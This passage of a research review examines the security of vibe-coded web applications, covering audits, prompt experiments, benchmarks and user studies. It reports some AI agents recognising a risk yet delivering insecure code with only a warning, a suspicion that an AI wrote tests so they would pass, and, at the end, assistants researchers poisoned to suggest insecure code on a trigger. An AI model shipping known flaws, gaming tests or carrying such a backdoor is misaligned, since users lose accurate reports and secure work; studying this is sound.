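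The most quoted figure from Wiz is also the hardest to interpret. The headline of its report says that one in five organizations are "exposed to systemic risks" in vibe-coded applications, while the text says that one in five use such platforms and put themselves at risk without meaning to. The figure could mean that a fifth of organizations had a faulty application, or that a fifth use such platforms and Wiz considers that a risk. The report gives no sample size and doesn't explain how Wiz counted. Even on the first reading, the figure is a share of organizations, so a company with 300 applications would count as exposed if one of them had a fault.

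The report is more useful for its examples, two of which had a login that ran entirely in the visitor's browser. The page's code contained the password, compared it with what the visitor typed, and stored the word "authenticated" in the browser if they matched. A stranger could read the password in the code, or store the word without using the login form. This login appears to work, and unlike the one with the forgotten password check, it rejects wrong passwords. Wiz says it worked with Lovable to change the model's standing instructions so that the model treats secrets in browser code as a risk.

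The table sets these studies beside Palmer's scan and the large count that Ganglani reported in November 2026.

| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 200 live applications, with their source code | 64% had broken access control |
| Palmer | 1,645 showcase sites, homepage requests only | 10.3% had inadequate rules |
| Ganglani's report | 159,041 Lovable applications | About 2.5% leaked private data |
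| Escape | About 5,600 applications, passive scan | More than 2,000 vulnerabilities, no share given |
| Red Access | More than 380,000 public assets | More than 2,000 applications with sensitive data |
| Wiz | Not stated | "1 in 5 organizations" |

The three percentages for applications, 64%, 10.3% and 2.5%, can all be right. An application can have broken access control without leaking private data, for example if an outsider can change the prices in a shop. It can also have a fault that only a signed-in user can reach, or one that a reader finds in the code but a scanner never triggers. The relevant figure is 64% for how many applications would fail a competent review and 2.5% for how many leak private data to anyone who looks, which is still a great many at Lovable's scale.

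### Whether the builders could read code

None of these audits establishes who built the applications. Escape writes about "users not familiar with security practices", and Wiz says many builders have "little to no technical background", but neither describes asking anyone. In The Hacker News, Red Access mentions a marketing manager with a campaign tracker and a finance team with a dashboard for the board. These examples are plausible but do not come from a survey. Red Access did write to a few dozen owners, and asking them whether they could read code would have produced at least a little evidence.

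The 200-application audit probably includes many applications by programmers. Claude Code began as a tool for people who write software, and someone who keeps a project in a public GitHub repository has at least come across programmers' habits. However, when Deng and colleagues compared the Lovable and Claude Code projects, they found that a similarly high share of each group had vulnerabilities and that the ranking of failure modes was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.86.

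If more of Claude Code's users than Lovable's can read code, as seems likely, this similarity suggests that the ability made little difference, perhaps because people who could have read the code didn't. That would fit Karpathy's original description of vibe coding. But the Lovable users who publish on GitHub may also be mostly programmers, in which case the comparison is not evidence about non-programmers. Separating the two explanations would require an audit that recorded each builder's skill.

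Being unable to read code matters more for some of these faults than for others. The owner of an application in Red Access's collection could have found the problem by opening its address in a private browser window, but didn't think to check or didn't know how the platform's settings worked. According to Axios, the researchers said that some of the tools made applications public unless users changed the setting. Wix, however, told WIRED that disabling Base44's access controls is "a deliberate, straightforward action". PPC Land (2026) argues that when thousands of users make the same mistake, the default settings are partly to blame. That seems right for the tools that default to public. A non-programmer would have more trouble finding the fault in a login that runs in the browser, because the login can appear to work even when tested carefully.

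Using public repositories may have affected the results in other ways. Many public projects are exercises or demonstrations, whose owners have less reason to secure them than a business with customers. Some faults also exist only because the code is public. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the application wrote backups of its database into the project folder, and the agent left it to the user to keep them out of the repository. The user uploaded everything, including customers' email addresses and scrambled passwords. Backups in a project that never left Lovable would not have been exposed this way. Attackers might also miss some faults in a private project that would be easy to exploit if they could read the source. The 91% is more likely too high than too low for non-programmers' private projects, but that is a guess. Waseem and colleagues scanned seven early vibe-coded products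 and also found missing authentication checks and secrets written into code, but their sample is too small to show whether the 91% is too high.

The companies behind the large scans all sell a remedy. Red Access ends its article by offering a free audit, Wiz explains in its report how customers can find their Lovable applications with its product, and Escape used its own commercial scanner. This gives them a reason to prefer large totals and to leave out denominators, and all three left out the one that matters. But this incentive doesn't explain the overall result. Deng and colleagues found the highest rate of faults, yet they also published the most about how they checked them, and their paper offers no product for sale.

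### How human-built applications compare

A high rate of faults would mean less if ordinary websites had the same rate. Deng and colleagues print their figures next to those of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of the ten main categories of web vulnerability. They found broken access control in 64% of applications, compared with 3.74% in OWASP's data. They warn readers not to compare the two directly, because the data differ in scope and in how people looked for faults. The warning is justified, because a team that reads all the code with AI auditors and then checks each finding by hand would find far more faults than routine testing does, whoever had written the code.

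The category rankings are a little safer to compare than the rates. Injection ranks second in the audit and fifth in OWASP's data, while authentication failures rank third in the audit and eighth in OWASP's data. Deng and colleagues take this as a hint that vibe coding is especially weak at checking who is making a request and what they have sent. They call it a qualitative signal, and the comparison doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

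A better comparison needs a similar test on applications that people wrote. *Betrayed by the Guardian* (2020) comes close. It examined 153 Android apps for parental control, long before AI app builders existed. Of these, 115 used Firebase, a Google service that, like Supabase, gives an app a ready-made database and relies on the developer to set the access rules. Eight of these 115 apps, or 7%, had insecure Firebase settings, which can let an outsider retrieve the unprotected data. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 3.5% to 13%, a range that includes Palmer's 10.3%.

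Companies selling child-monitoring products left their databases open at a rate not clearly different from that of early Lovable sites. The comparison is rough because Palmer's rate could be too low or too high, but it makes it hard to argue that open databases are a problem only in AI-written applications.

The Microsoft Power Apps exposures of 2021 are closer to the physiotherapist's situation, since Power Apps lets office workers build applications with little or no code. That August, the security company UpGuard reported that 47 organizations, including state governments and large companies, had exposed about 38 million records through Power Apps websites. Builders could publish a table as a data feed, which anyone could read unless the builder had also switched on table permissions. Microsoft later changed the default for new sites. No language model wrote these applications, but the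 fault was almost the same as in a Supabase table without row-level security, because the application looked right even when the separate protection setting was off. UpGuard's count also has no denominator, so it doesn't show whether Power Apps was safer than Lovable.

Professionals have made this mistake too. Dor Zvi, who runs Red Access, compared his findings in WIRED to the years when companies such as Verizon exposed files through wrong settings in Amazon's cloud storage. Many people in the security industry partly blamed Amazon for making the settings confusing. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) searched the web for exposed keys to just 14 services and concluded that exposure is more common than people had believed. Most of the leaks arose when developers' tools packaged the code for the browser, so some of the secrets in the vibe-coded applications would probably have leaked from conventional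 ones too.

Researchers have also compared AI-written and human-written code directly, with conflicting results. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) ran CodeQL, a tool that searches code for patterns of known faults, on matched samples from real projects. The AI code produced 10.04 alerts per thousand lines and the human code 13.56. High-risk alerts were about equally common in both, and the human code contained more passwords and keys. In JavaScript, the main language of vibe-coded web applications, alert rates were similar. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), by contrast, reports models that produced vulnerable samples at rates substantially above the human baseline of 5.55%. In Python, ChatGPT's code had 13,419 instances of a fault that can let an attacker run commands on the server, compared with 2,243 in the human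 code.

The models in the 2025 comparison are old, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither comparison fits the problem well, because a tool that searches for bad patterns in code can fail to detect that a database rule is missing, and missing rules caused the best-known incidents. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that direct comparisons of the security of human and AI code remain narrow, and that studies of code in real repositories generally don't compare each AI program with a human-written one that does the same thing. In a proper test, programmers would build a booking site, non-programmers would build the same site with an app builder, and auditors would check both in the same way.

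Even that test would assume that a programmer would otherwise have written the application, which often isn't true. A physiotherapist who couldn't use Lovable would probably subscribe to a booking service or keep a paper diary rather than hire a developer. In The Hacker News, Red Access makes a similar point about companies. When teams used to sign up for a tool such as Trello without permission, their data at least went to a vendor with user accounts and activity logs. An application that a team builds itself may have neither. If vibe coding mostly replaces products like these, it could expose more data even if models write code as securely as the average programmer.

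## Experiments on what the tools produce when nobody asks for security

The conversation that produced an application has usually disappeared by the time anyone audits it. In an experiment, researchers write the request, so they know whether it asked for security. They can also repeat it with one thing changed, such as the wording, the model or the agent harness.

### Replaying 70 known flaws

Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit and tested whether an agent would introduce them again. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, either by going back to the previous saved version or by removing only the faulty code. They then asked the agent for the same feature and, once it had finished, checked by hand for the same or a similar vulnerability. The 70 cover seven of the eight failure modes from the audit. The researchers left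 out the eighth, hallucination, because they could not reproduce it reliably.

In the baseline configuration, GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, ran in the default harness with a short prompt of the kind a non-expert might write. Seven other configurations each differed from the baseline in one way. All eight were run three times on each of the 70 vulnerabilities, for a total of 1,680 runs.

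| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Prompt adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness includes a reusable set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt adds "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt adds "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
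| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

The small differences in this table mean little. Using the stronger model changed the result by one run from the baseline, and asking for a review changed it by four. Repeats of the same task tend to give the same result, so 210 runs provide less information than 210 separate tasks would. The gaps of about 14 points or more are harder to attribute to chance.

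The 25.7% counts only the flaw the researchers were looking for, so an agent that avoided that flaw but introduced another would pass. On the other hand, every task was one that an agent had already got wrong, and an ordinary task is probably less risky. For both reasons, the figure doesn't measure the chance that an application will be insecure. Most flaws did not return, but that isn't good evidence that newer models are safer, because some of the original mistakes were presumably bad luck and the same model would have avoided them on a second attempt.

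Even the best configurations leave a lot of risk once an application has several places where a flaw could appear. The audited applications averaged about six vulnerabilities each. If an application has six such places and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.743⁶, or about 83%, at the baseline rate, and still about 50% with "ready for production".

A non-programmer could easily type "ready for production" without knowing anything about security, but wouldn't know which general request will work. Adding "review your changes", which sounds at least as careful, did not reduce the largest group of flaws, in which the code breaks a security rule nobody had mentioned. These flaws appeared in 24.2% of runs with or without that instruction, compared with 6.1% for "ready for production". Deng and colleagues think the production wording works because it makes robustness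 part of what counts as finished. An agent asked only to review its work may be checking it against the original request, which contains no security requirements.

The worst and least intuitive result came from the detailed prompts, which asked for the same features in more technical terms and produced flaws almost twice as often. From the records of the runs, the researchers concluded that the agent followed the detailed instructions more literally and used less of its own judgment about security. None of the prompts revealed the security requirement being tested, so the result applies to technical detail that leaves security out. A programmer who knows the risks would address some of them in a long specification. A non-programmer who has a chatbot turn an idea into a technical specification, then pastes it into an app builder, could well end up with the detail but not the security. The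 paper advises users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand.

At baseline, flaws that had come from fixing an error were the most likely to return, appearing in 13 of 27 runs. The production wording and the security instructions each cut this to 7 of 27. These figures are rough because the group contains only nine vulnerabilities.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw came back, the agent explicitly identified the risk but still delivered the insecure code. Often it wrote a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. A programmer might act on a comment saying that a route needs an access check before launch, but the physiotherapist will never open the file. A warning in the conversation is more likely to help, but the physiotherapist would have to understand it and realize that the agent has not already fixed the problem.

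Results also varied between identical runs. In 123 of the 560 combinations of vulnerability and configuration (22%), the flaw appeared in some repeats but not in others. Two physiotherapists could therefore type the same request into the same tool and get one safe site and one unsafe site that look alike. A tool can also pass a test one day and fail it the next, even if nobody has changed it.

### Asking for security in so many words

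The phrase "ready for production" only hints at security. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested the effect of asking for it explicitly. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), each built applications from 100 written specifications, ranging from single-purpose utilities to platforms with several user roles. Each agent built every application twice, using a different prompt each time. One prompt contained only the specification and a request for a runnable application. The other added one paragraph that told the agent to follow OWASP's advice and listed concrete measures, including password hashing, secure cookies and access control that limits users to their own data.

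Andročec then ran the same set of scanners on all 400 applications. Some scanners searched the code for suspicious patterns, some checked installed packages against lists of known faults, and others probed the running application. Applications built with the plain prompt averaged about 20 findings with either agent. With the security paragraph, the average was 13.2 for Claude Code and 13.8 for Codex. After adjustment for agent, programming language and task complexity, applications built with the paragraph had about 65% as many findings as those built without it (rate ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71).

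These findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities. A code scanner reports a pattern that often indicates a fault, but someone still has to work out whether an outsider could reach that code and exploit it. A dependency scanner reports that an installed package has a known fault, even if the application never uses the faulty part. Andročec removed 832 findings that the test setup had probably caused, but did not check whether any of the remaining 6,721 were exploitable. In Deng and colleagues' audit, people checked the distinct candidates and confirmed only 56% of them.

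Scanners also miss faults. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) describes the smaller experiment that the 400-application one grew out of. It used six applications, each built with and without a security section in the prompt, and included manual testing. Andročec confirmed 75 of 85 candidate findings, 51 in the versions built without the security section and 24 in those built with it. Only manual testing uncovered the most severe fault.

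This is a particular problem for the fault behind the incidents at Linkable and Moltbook. The paragraph included an instruction to keep users away from each other's data, but the scans that Andročec describes don't include signing in as one user and trying to open another's records. More than half of the findings came from a passive scan of the running application, and most of the improvement was in things such a scan can detect, like missing security headers and cookie settings. Those are worth fixing, but adding the headers would lower an application's count even if it still showed every client's injuries to every other client.

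As a side effect, the paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared, from an average of 3.2 to 6.3 for Claude Code and from 3.0 to 6.5 for Codex. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but high-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, so the total went up.

Part of the growth came from security features that the application didn't need. The first specification in the set is for a page that greets visitors by the name they enter. It has no passwords or accounts, but the paragraph still requires password hashing and account protection. Among the JavaScript applications whose specifications mention no users or accounts, 95% declared a login or session package when the prompt included the paragraph, compared with 45% when it didn't.

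The extra package warnings came from three packages, whose installation tools had the known faults. One was `bcrypt`, which hashes passwords. Some agents chose `bcryptjs` instead, which does the same job without those tools. The 12 JavaScript applications that used only such alternatives had no high-severity package warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three packages averaged 5.1. Andročec noticed this pattern after the fact, in a small group that one agent had mostly built, so it needs a proper test. But a non-programmer has no way to choose between `bcrypt` and `bcryptjs`, or even to notice that the agent has chosen.

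The security prompt was also longer than the plain one, and no third group received an equally long paragraph about something else, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of asking for security from the effect of a longer prompt. Each combination ran only once, and Deng and colleagues' repeated runs varied a lot, so individual results are uncertain. The average effect across 200 pairs is still well established. It may have been smaller for complex applications (reductions of 26% to 30%) than for simple ones (37% to 41%), but the evidence for that difference is weak.

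### Tasks that programmers once got wrong

Earlier benchmarks produced much more alarming figures. BaxBench tested models on writing the server side of web applications, in 392 combinations of task and framework, and then ran attacks against the results. According to Andročec's summary, roughly half of the working programs were exploitable. This figure counts only successful attacks, so it doesn't include unconfirmed findings. But the models are now old, and each answered a single prompt instead of working as an agent that could run and revise its code. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs for only 62% of the tasks.

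SusVibes, from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on existing software. The researchers looked for cases in which the programmers of an open-source Python project had built a feature with a security flaw and later fixed the flaw. They removed the feature from the flawed version and had an agent write a request for it that described what it should do without mentioning the security concern. The agent under test then had to rebuild the feature. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another, adapted from the original fix, checked whether the old flaw was back.

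The SWE-Agent harness with Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the first set of tests, writing working code in 57.0% of the 186 tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure, so about four in five of the working ones had the flaw.

SusVibes includes only tasks in which human programmers had shipped a security flaw, so its results don't show how agents compare with people. The original programmers, though competent, would score zero on their first attempts, and an agent that fails most of the tasks may be no worse than the average maintainer of such a project.

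The traps are also much subtler than an open `bookings` table. The projects average 236,000 lines of code. In one task, the agent had to write a password-checking function for Django, a popular web framework. Its version worked, but it answered immediately for accounts without a usable password instead of running a dummy calculation to take the usual amount of time. An attacker could time the answers to find out which usernames exist. Few programmers would catch this in review, and a physiotherapist would be even less likely to.

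### What happened with newer models

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs a public leaderboard based on an extended version of SusVibes. In its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with results up to May 2026, the highest share of solutions that both worked and were secure was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in the Cursor harness. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 37.4% and GPT-6 Astra 34.1%, according to *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). An earlier entry, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4, stands at 7.8%, somewhat lower than in the original study. Endor Labs instructs the agents to follow security best practices, so these scores are for code written with a general reminder about security.

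Because the original repairs are public, a model may reproduce one from its training data. Endor Labs checks for signs of this and deducts the points. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that this correction lowers Claude Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1 from 41.3% to 37.4%, which puts Fable 5.1 ahead. The corrected scores are the relevant ones for a new booking site, which has no published repair for the model to reproduce.

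Endor Labs puts the uncertainty of a score at two to three points either way, so small gaps on the board mean little. The gain since early 2026 is far larger. Haynes also calculates how often working code was secure. For Fable 5.1, this was 67 of 156 solutions, or 43%. Haynes describes the rise from about 30% to 42% as a step change. That is right for OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's Opus 5 had already reached 43.9%, so Fable 5.1 mainly added more working code.

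More working code has both benefits and drawbacks for a non-programmer. The physiotherapist will notice a broken feature but will publish an insecure one that works. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of tasks that ended with working but insecure code.

| Harness and model | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% |
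| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 73.7% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |

Fable 5.1 wrote secure code almost five times as often as Claude Sonnet 4, but the share of tasks that ended with a hidden flaw was about the same. Fable 5.1 solved many tasks that Sonnet 4 had failed, and roughly half of its working solutions still had the flaw. These tasks are unusually hard, so the percentages don't apply to booking sites, but the same thing could happen there. As models improve, fewer projects will be too broken to publish.

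The rows for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which have identical working scores, show that working code is a poor guide to security. The harness matters too, though it is harder to say how much. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29% for security in Cursor and just under 20% in Claude Code, and attributes the difference to the harness. But the Claude Code run had frequent timeouts, which may account for part of the gap. GPT-5.5's security scores differed little between harnesses, at 24.0% in Cursor and 22.4% in Codex, even though it got 84.9% of tasks working in Cursor and only 62.6% in Codex.

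### Scripts for office workers

Most of these experiments give agents jobs that a software company might have. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) instead chose tasks with office workers in mind. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each for three small automation scripts: one that collects product prices from a website, one that sends templated emails, and one that sorts incoming files into folders. They then had Claude Code review the nine scripts. They report that every script had exploitable vulnerabilities and that the three products differed too little for the choice between them to matter much.

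The method can't support the second conclusion. The researchers told Claude Code to list no more than five problems per script, and it listed exactly five for each of the nine scripts, 45 in total, so the count can't distinguish a script with six problems from one with thirty. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand or tried to exploit them. Merging duplicates left 17 types of problem, including unused code and a missing time limit on web requests, which are more untidy than dangerous. The list also includes some serious types, such as letting whoever supplies the recipient list insert extra headers into outgoing emails.

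The prompts aren't very typical of non-programmers either. They specify Python 3.10 or later and ask for a requirements file, and the one for the price collector names two code libraries and mentions CSS selectors. These prompts are closer to Deng and colleagues' detailed technical prompt than to their short one. The study makes a reasonable case that people will use AI to check AI-written scripts because they have no other reviewer, but it doesn't test how well those checks work.

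### Where the results conflict

Reminding the tools about security helped in some experiments but made little difference in others. In Andročec's work, a full paragraph about security cut findings by a third, and in Deng and colleagues' replays, a three-word reminder more than halved the flaws. Hints did little in SusVibes. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent first pick likely weaknesses from a list, its secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Telling the agent the exact type of weakness brought the secure share only to 15.1%. In BaxBench, a general reminder helped models that reason before answering, but not the others.

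Andročec suggests that a reminder works when the agent is building from scratch and can still choose the defaults, but does little when it is adding to existing software. This can't fully explain the results, because Deng and colleagues' agents were also adding to existing projects. Two other differences probably matter more. The SusVibes agents had already received a general security reminder in the baseline, so the experiment measured only what further hints added. The flaws in SusVibes are also subtle enough to have fooled experienced maintainers, while many of those in the replays break rules that any web security course covers. A reminder can get an agent to apply what it knows, but to avoid the Django timing flaw, the agent would have to work out something specific to that code.

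On this reading, the results are fairly encouraging for booking sites, which typically have faults of the ordinary kind, but they give less reason to hope that a good prompt can replace a review.

A stronger model produces more secure code in some comparisons but not in others. In the replays, moving from the weakest model to the middle one cut the flaws from 39.5% to 25.7%, but moving to the strongest made no further difference. The leaderboard shows large gains, which is compatible with the replays because it covers several generations of models, while the replays compare three models from one generation. Zhao and colleagues found an exception to the gains across generations. On tasks that all four of their models had solved, Gemini 3 Pro's code was secure less often than that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro (21.4% versus 30.4%). The older model solved at most 37 tasks in any harness,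 so this comparison depends on very few cases.

Models are probably getting better at security, but more slowly than at producing something that works, and paying for the top current model probably adds little security. For non-programmers, the wording of the request and the instructions in the harness seem to matter more than the choice of model, at least for ordinary flaws. Users control only the wording, since the harness belongs to the app builder.

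### Conditions the experiments left out

These experiments all tested coding agents and chatbots, most of them made for programmers, rather than app builders such as Lovable and its competitors, which add their own instructions, templates and scans. An app builder's instructions may already include something like the security instructions that brought the flaws down to 11.9%. If so, the 25.7% baseline is too high for apps built with it. But 64% of the audited applications had broken access control, which suggests that such measures had not solved the problem when people built those applications, though some app builders have changed their tools since.

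The experiments are also very short. The median application in Andročec's study took 175 seconds to generate from one prompt, and nobody asked for changes afterward. In Deng and colleagues' collection, about 64% of projects had at least 25 saved changes. Some of the failure modes, such as forgotten obligations, can arise only over a history like that. The replays recreate single moments from such histories, but not the accumulation of requests. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, come somewhat closer. In 12 sessions, they had two agents build a web application with logins, file uploads and admin controls, using prompts that specified the features and left security open. They then ran 33 exploit tests on the results. They conclude that the overall scores mostly reflect the web framework used. If that is right, part of what other studies attribute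 to a model or a prompt may come from the framework's ready-made code.

Test applications also contain no real data. An open `bookings` table with one test appointment harms nobody until clients start describing their injuries in it, and the experiment would be over by then. The experiments don't cover mistakes made outside the code either, such as an owner choosing the wrong visibility setting or uploading a customer list to the wrong place.

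Finally, researchers wrote all the prompts, including the ones meant to sound like a non-expert's. They know what a security requirement is and had to leave it out on purpose. Real non-programmers may ask for things that no researcher thought of, like a link that lets the receptionist see everything without logging in. They may also do better than the experiments assume, by asking what a warning means before they publish. No user was present to ask in the 90 runs where the agent recognized the risk and went ahead.

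## Studies of whether users notice faults in generated code

Deng and colleagues point out that many agents leave security review, deployment and maintenance to users who had little part in the technical work and may not be able to do any of these tasks. Researchers have studied what users do with generated code by surveying them, watching them work, and giving them code with known mistakes. Most participants in these studies were programmers.

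### Non-programmers with a plain-language explanation

The most direct test of non-programmers is *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), in which marketing and sales staff judged data analyses that a model had produced by writing and running code. Participants read a plain-language account of the code and its results but never saw the code itself. The researchers had checked each account against the code and corrected it where necessary. The first survey had ten participants, none with professional experience in programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical TV company.

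The researchers took several steps to make participants check the AI's work carefully. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some may be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words. They earned $8, and the three best performers got another $6. Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently. Many flaws were found by only one person, and all ten missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad business decision.

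Participants needed no technical knowledge to notice several of these flaws. When asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, the model tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. The model also explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants didn't notice, although they worked in marketing or sales. In general, they were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. This is discouraging for the physiotherapist's booking site, where the most likely fault is a missing rule.

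In a second survey, with 18 new participants and new analyses, Virk and Liu broke the explanations into clearly separated steps. For half of each participant's tasks, they also listed two alternatives to every step. With the steps alone, 8 of 9 people noticed the pricing flaw, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. With the alternatives added, only 4 of 9 did. The improvement from 5 of 10 to 8 of 9 is encouraging but weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time in groups this small, and this was the only flaw for which the formatting helped substantially. The alternatives seemed to help on four of the eight tasks, though often by prompting people to think harder rather than by pointing to the flaw.

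The task was data analysis, not security, so the study is only indirect evidence about vibe-coded applications. Its participants had advantages the physiotherapist lacks, including a warning, a bonus, an accurate explanation and a subject close to their own work. However, some of the analyses were hard to judge without knowing statistics, whereas anyone would understand the sentence "strangers can read every client's injury notes", and a non-programmer who saw it would probably object. But Virk and Liu made sure their explanations were complete, and an app builder's explanation won't include the open table if the tool failed to detect it.

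### Whether vibe coders look at the code

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-generated code and similar awareness of its limitations. However, some non-developers said they never check the code before using it, while nobody in the other two groups did. About 45% of professionals said they always check. The less experienced participants relied more on prompting the AI again and had more trouble understanding the code when something went wrong.

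Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap" because people know about the risk but differ in their ability to respond to it. Warning non-programmers that AI code can be insecure would therefore probably achieve little. The figures are self-reported, and a non-developer who claims to check the code may mean clicking through the application's pages. The professionals' answers aren't especially reassuring either, since fewer than half said they always check.

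*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 20 YouTube videos about vibe coding, seven of which showed coding sessions with 254 prompts in total. Two of the seven coders had no formal training as programmers, and neither read the code. Four of the five professionals read at least some of it. But across all seven sessions, the coders rejected the AI's changes only six times, and one professional accounted for five of those.

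One of the untrained coders worked for nearly five hours without opening a file. When an error wouldn't go away, this person spent about an hour sending 31 prompts in a row that contained only error messages. The coder also set the agent to run commands on the computer without asking permission. The coder complained about the AI's mistakes and envied senior developers who would recognize the unfamiliar term in an error message, but could judge an error only by asking the model whether it was important.

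The professionals asked more pointed questions. One asked whether letting users add any header to a request was a security vulnerability. Another suspected that the AI had written its tests so that they would pass, inspected the values in the running program, and found a bug. A non-programmer would be unlikely to think of these questions, so programming knowledge may help even people who don't read the code. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) fits this idea, because its participants worked on a platform that hid the code, but it concerns skill at vibe coding in general, not security.

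The videos are limited evidence. People filming themselves may exaggerate, and one professional told the audience they were "full out vibe coding" before accepting everything unread. All seven coders used tools such as Cursor and Claude Code, some alongside a chatbot, and only one also used an app builder. The study can show who looked at the code but not what anyone missed, because Chou and colleagues didn't audit the finished programs. One untrained creator, who spoke about vibe coding in a separate video, knew the code needed review and had asked professional developers to identify security problems.

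### How much better programmers do

Researchers have tested programmers much more thoroughly than non-programmers. In the best-known early experiment, from 2023, Neil Perry and colleagues gave security-related tasks to 47 students and professionals, some of whom had help from OpenAI's Codex model. According to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), participants with the AI wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Other early experiments were less alarming. One with 58 students found that AI help increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. Codex is long out of date, but newer studies have also found overconfidence.

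Mousavi and colleagues recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing website. Each developer completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a desktop application count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. The researchers told the developers in advance that they would evaluate the code's security as well as whether it worked.

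Copilot made developers much more likely to produce working code. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But none of the code the researchers reviewed was fully secure, with or without AI. For example, in every version, the code for the encrypted connection failed to check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a certificate for a different server could have intercepted the traffic.

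"Fully secure" is a demanding standard because it meant avoiding every mistake on the reviewers' list, and all the developers made some of the same ones. Their confidence is therefore more informative than the failure rate. Depending on the task and condition, between 63% and 77% agreed that they had solved the task securely. Developers disagreed in only 11 of the 88 self-assessments, three for tasks done with Copilot and eight for tasks done without it, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these answers.

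Only seven developers mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of them had copied the wording from the task description. Of the two who raised it deliberately, one asked for a security review, received a list of recommendations, and finished without fixing the remaining faults. The other asked Copilot to double-check its work, and Copilot fixed a connection that had accepted any certificate.

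Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify one, and 42% of the missing name checks. On the Gmail task, it never mentioned several faults. A non-programmer could easily make the same request but couldn't tell which faults were left.

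Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, observed 14 professional engineers using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had just interviewed them about security, so the subject should have been on their minds. The engineers chose from three tasks: adding a feature that updates a user's profile, setting up a new project, or fixing a file upload function that mixed up different users' files. None mentioned security in the first prompt (one passage of the paper says 12 of the 14 didn't), and only two caught security problems that the task hadn't pointed out.

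One of those two caught the kind of fault that threatens the booking site. Gemini had written a profile feature that took the user's ID from the incoming request, which the sender can alter, instead of from the record of who had signed in, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The engineer noticed this immediately and without prompting. A physiotherapist testing the same feature would see their own profile update correctly and have no reason to suspect a fault.

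The other engineer found a problem by asking Gemini, after it had finished the fix, whether there were any more security concerns. Its answer included attacks that flood a service with requests, which the engineer admitted not having thought of. This took little code reading, and a non-programmer could have asked the same question, so only one of the 14 clearly did something that requires a programmer.

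The engineers' length of experience, with and without AI tools, did not predict who would do well, though a group of 14 could reveal only a very large difference. They may also be more careful in their jobs. One was satisfied with the AI's output in the session but said, "in actual job life, I wouldn't be." Several said they review code more thoroughly when it is going to real users. That is plausible, but what people said about security in the study's interviews was a poor guide to what they did minutes later.

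### Assistants that researchers had poisoned

In these studies, the faults were accidental. In three other experiments, participants used an assistant that researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code when a request contained a trigger. All three used small models that are far behind current tools.

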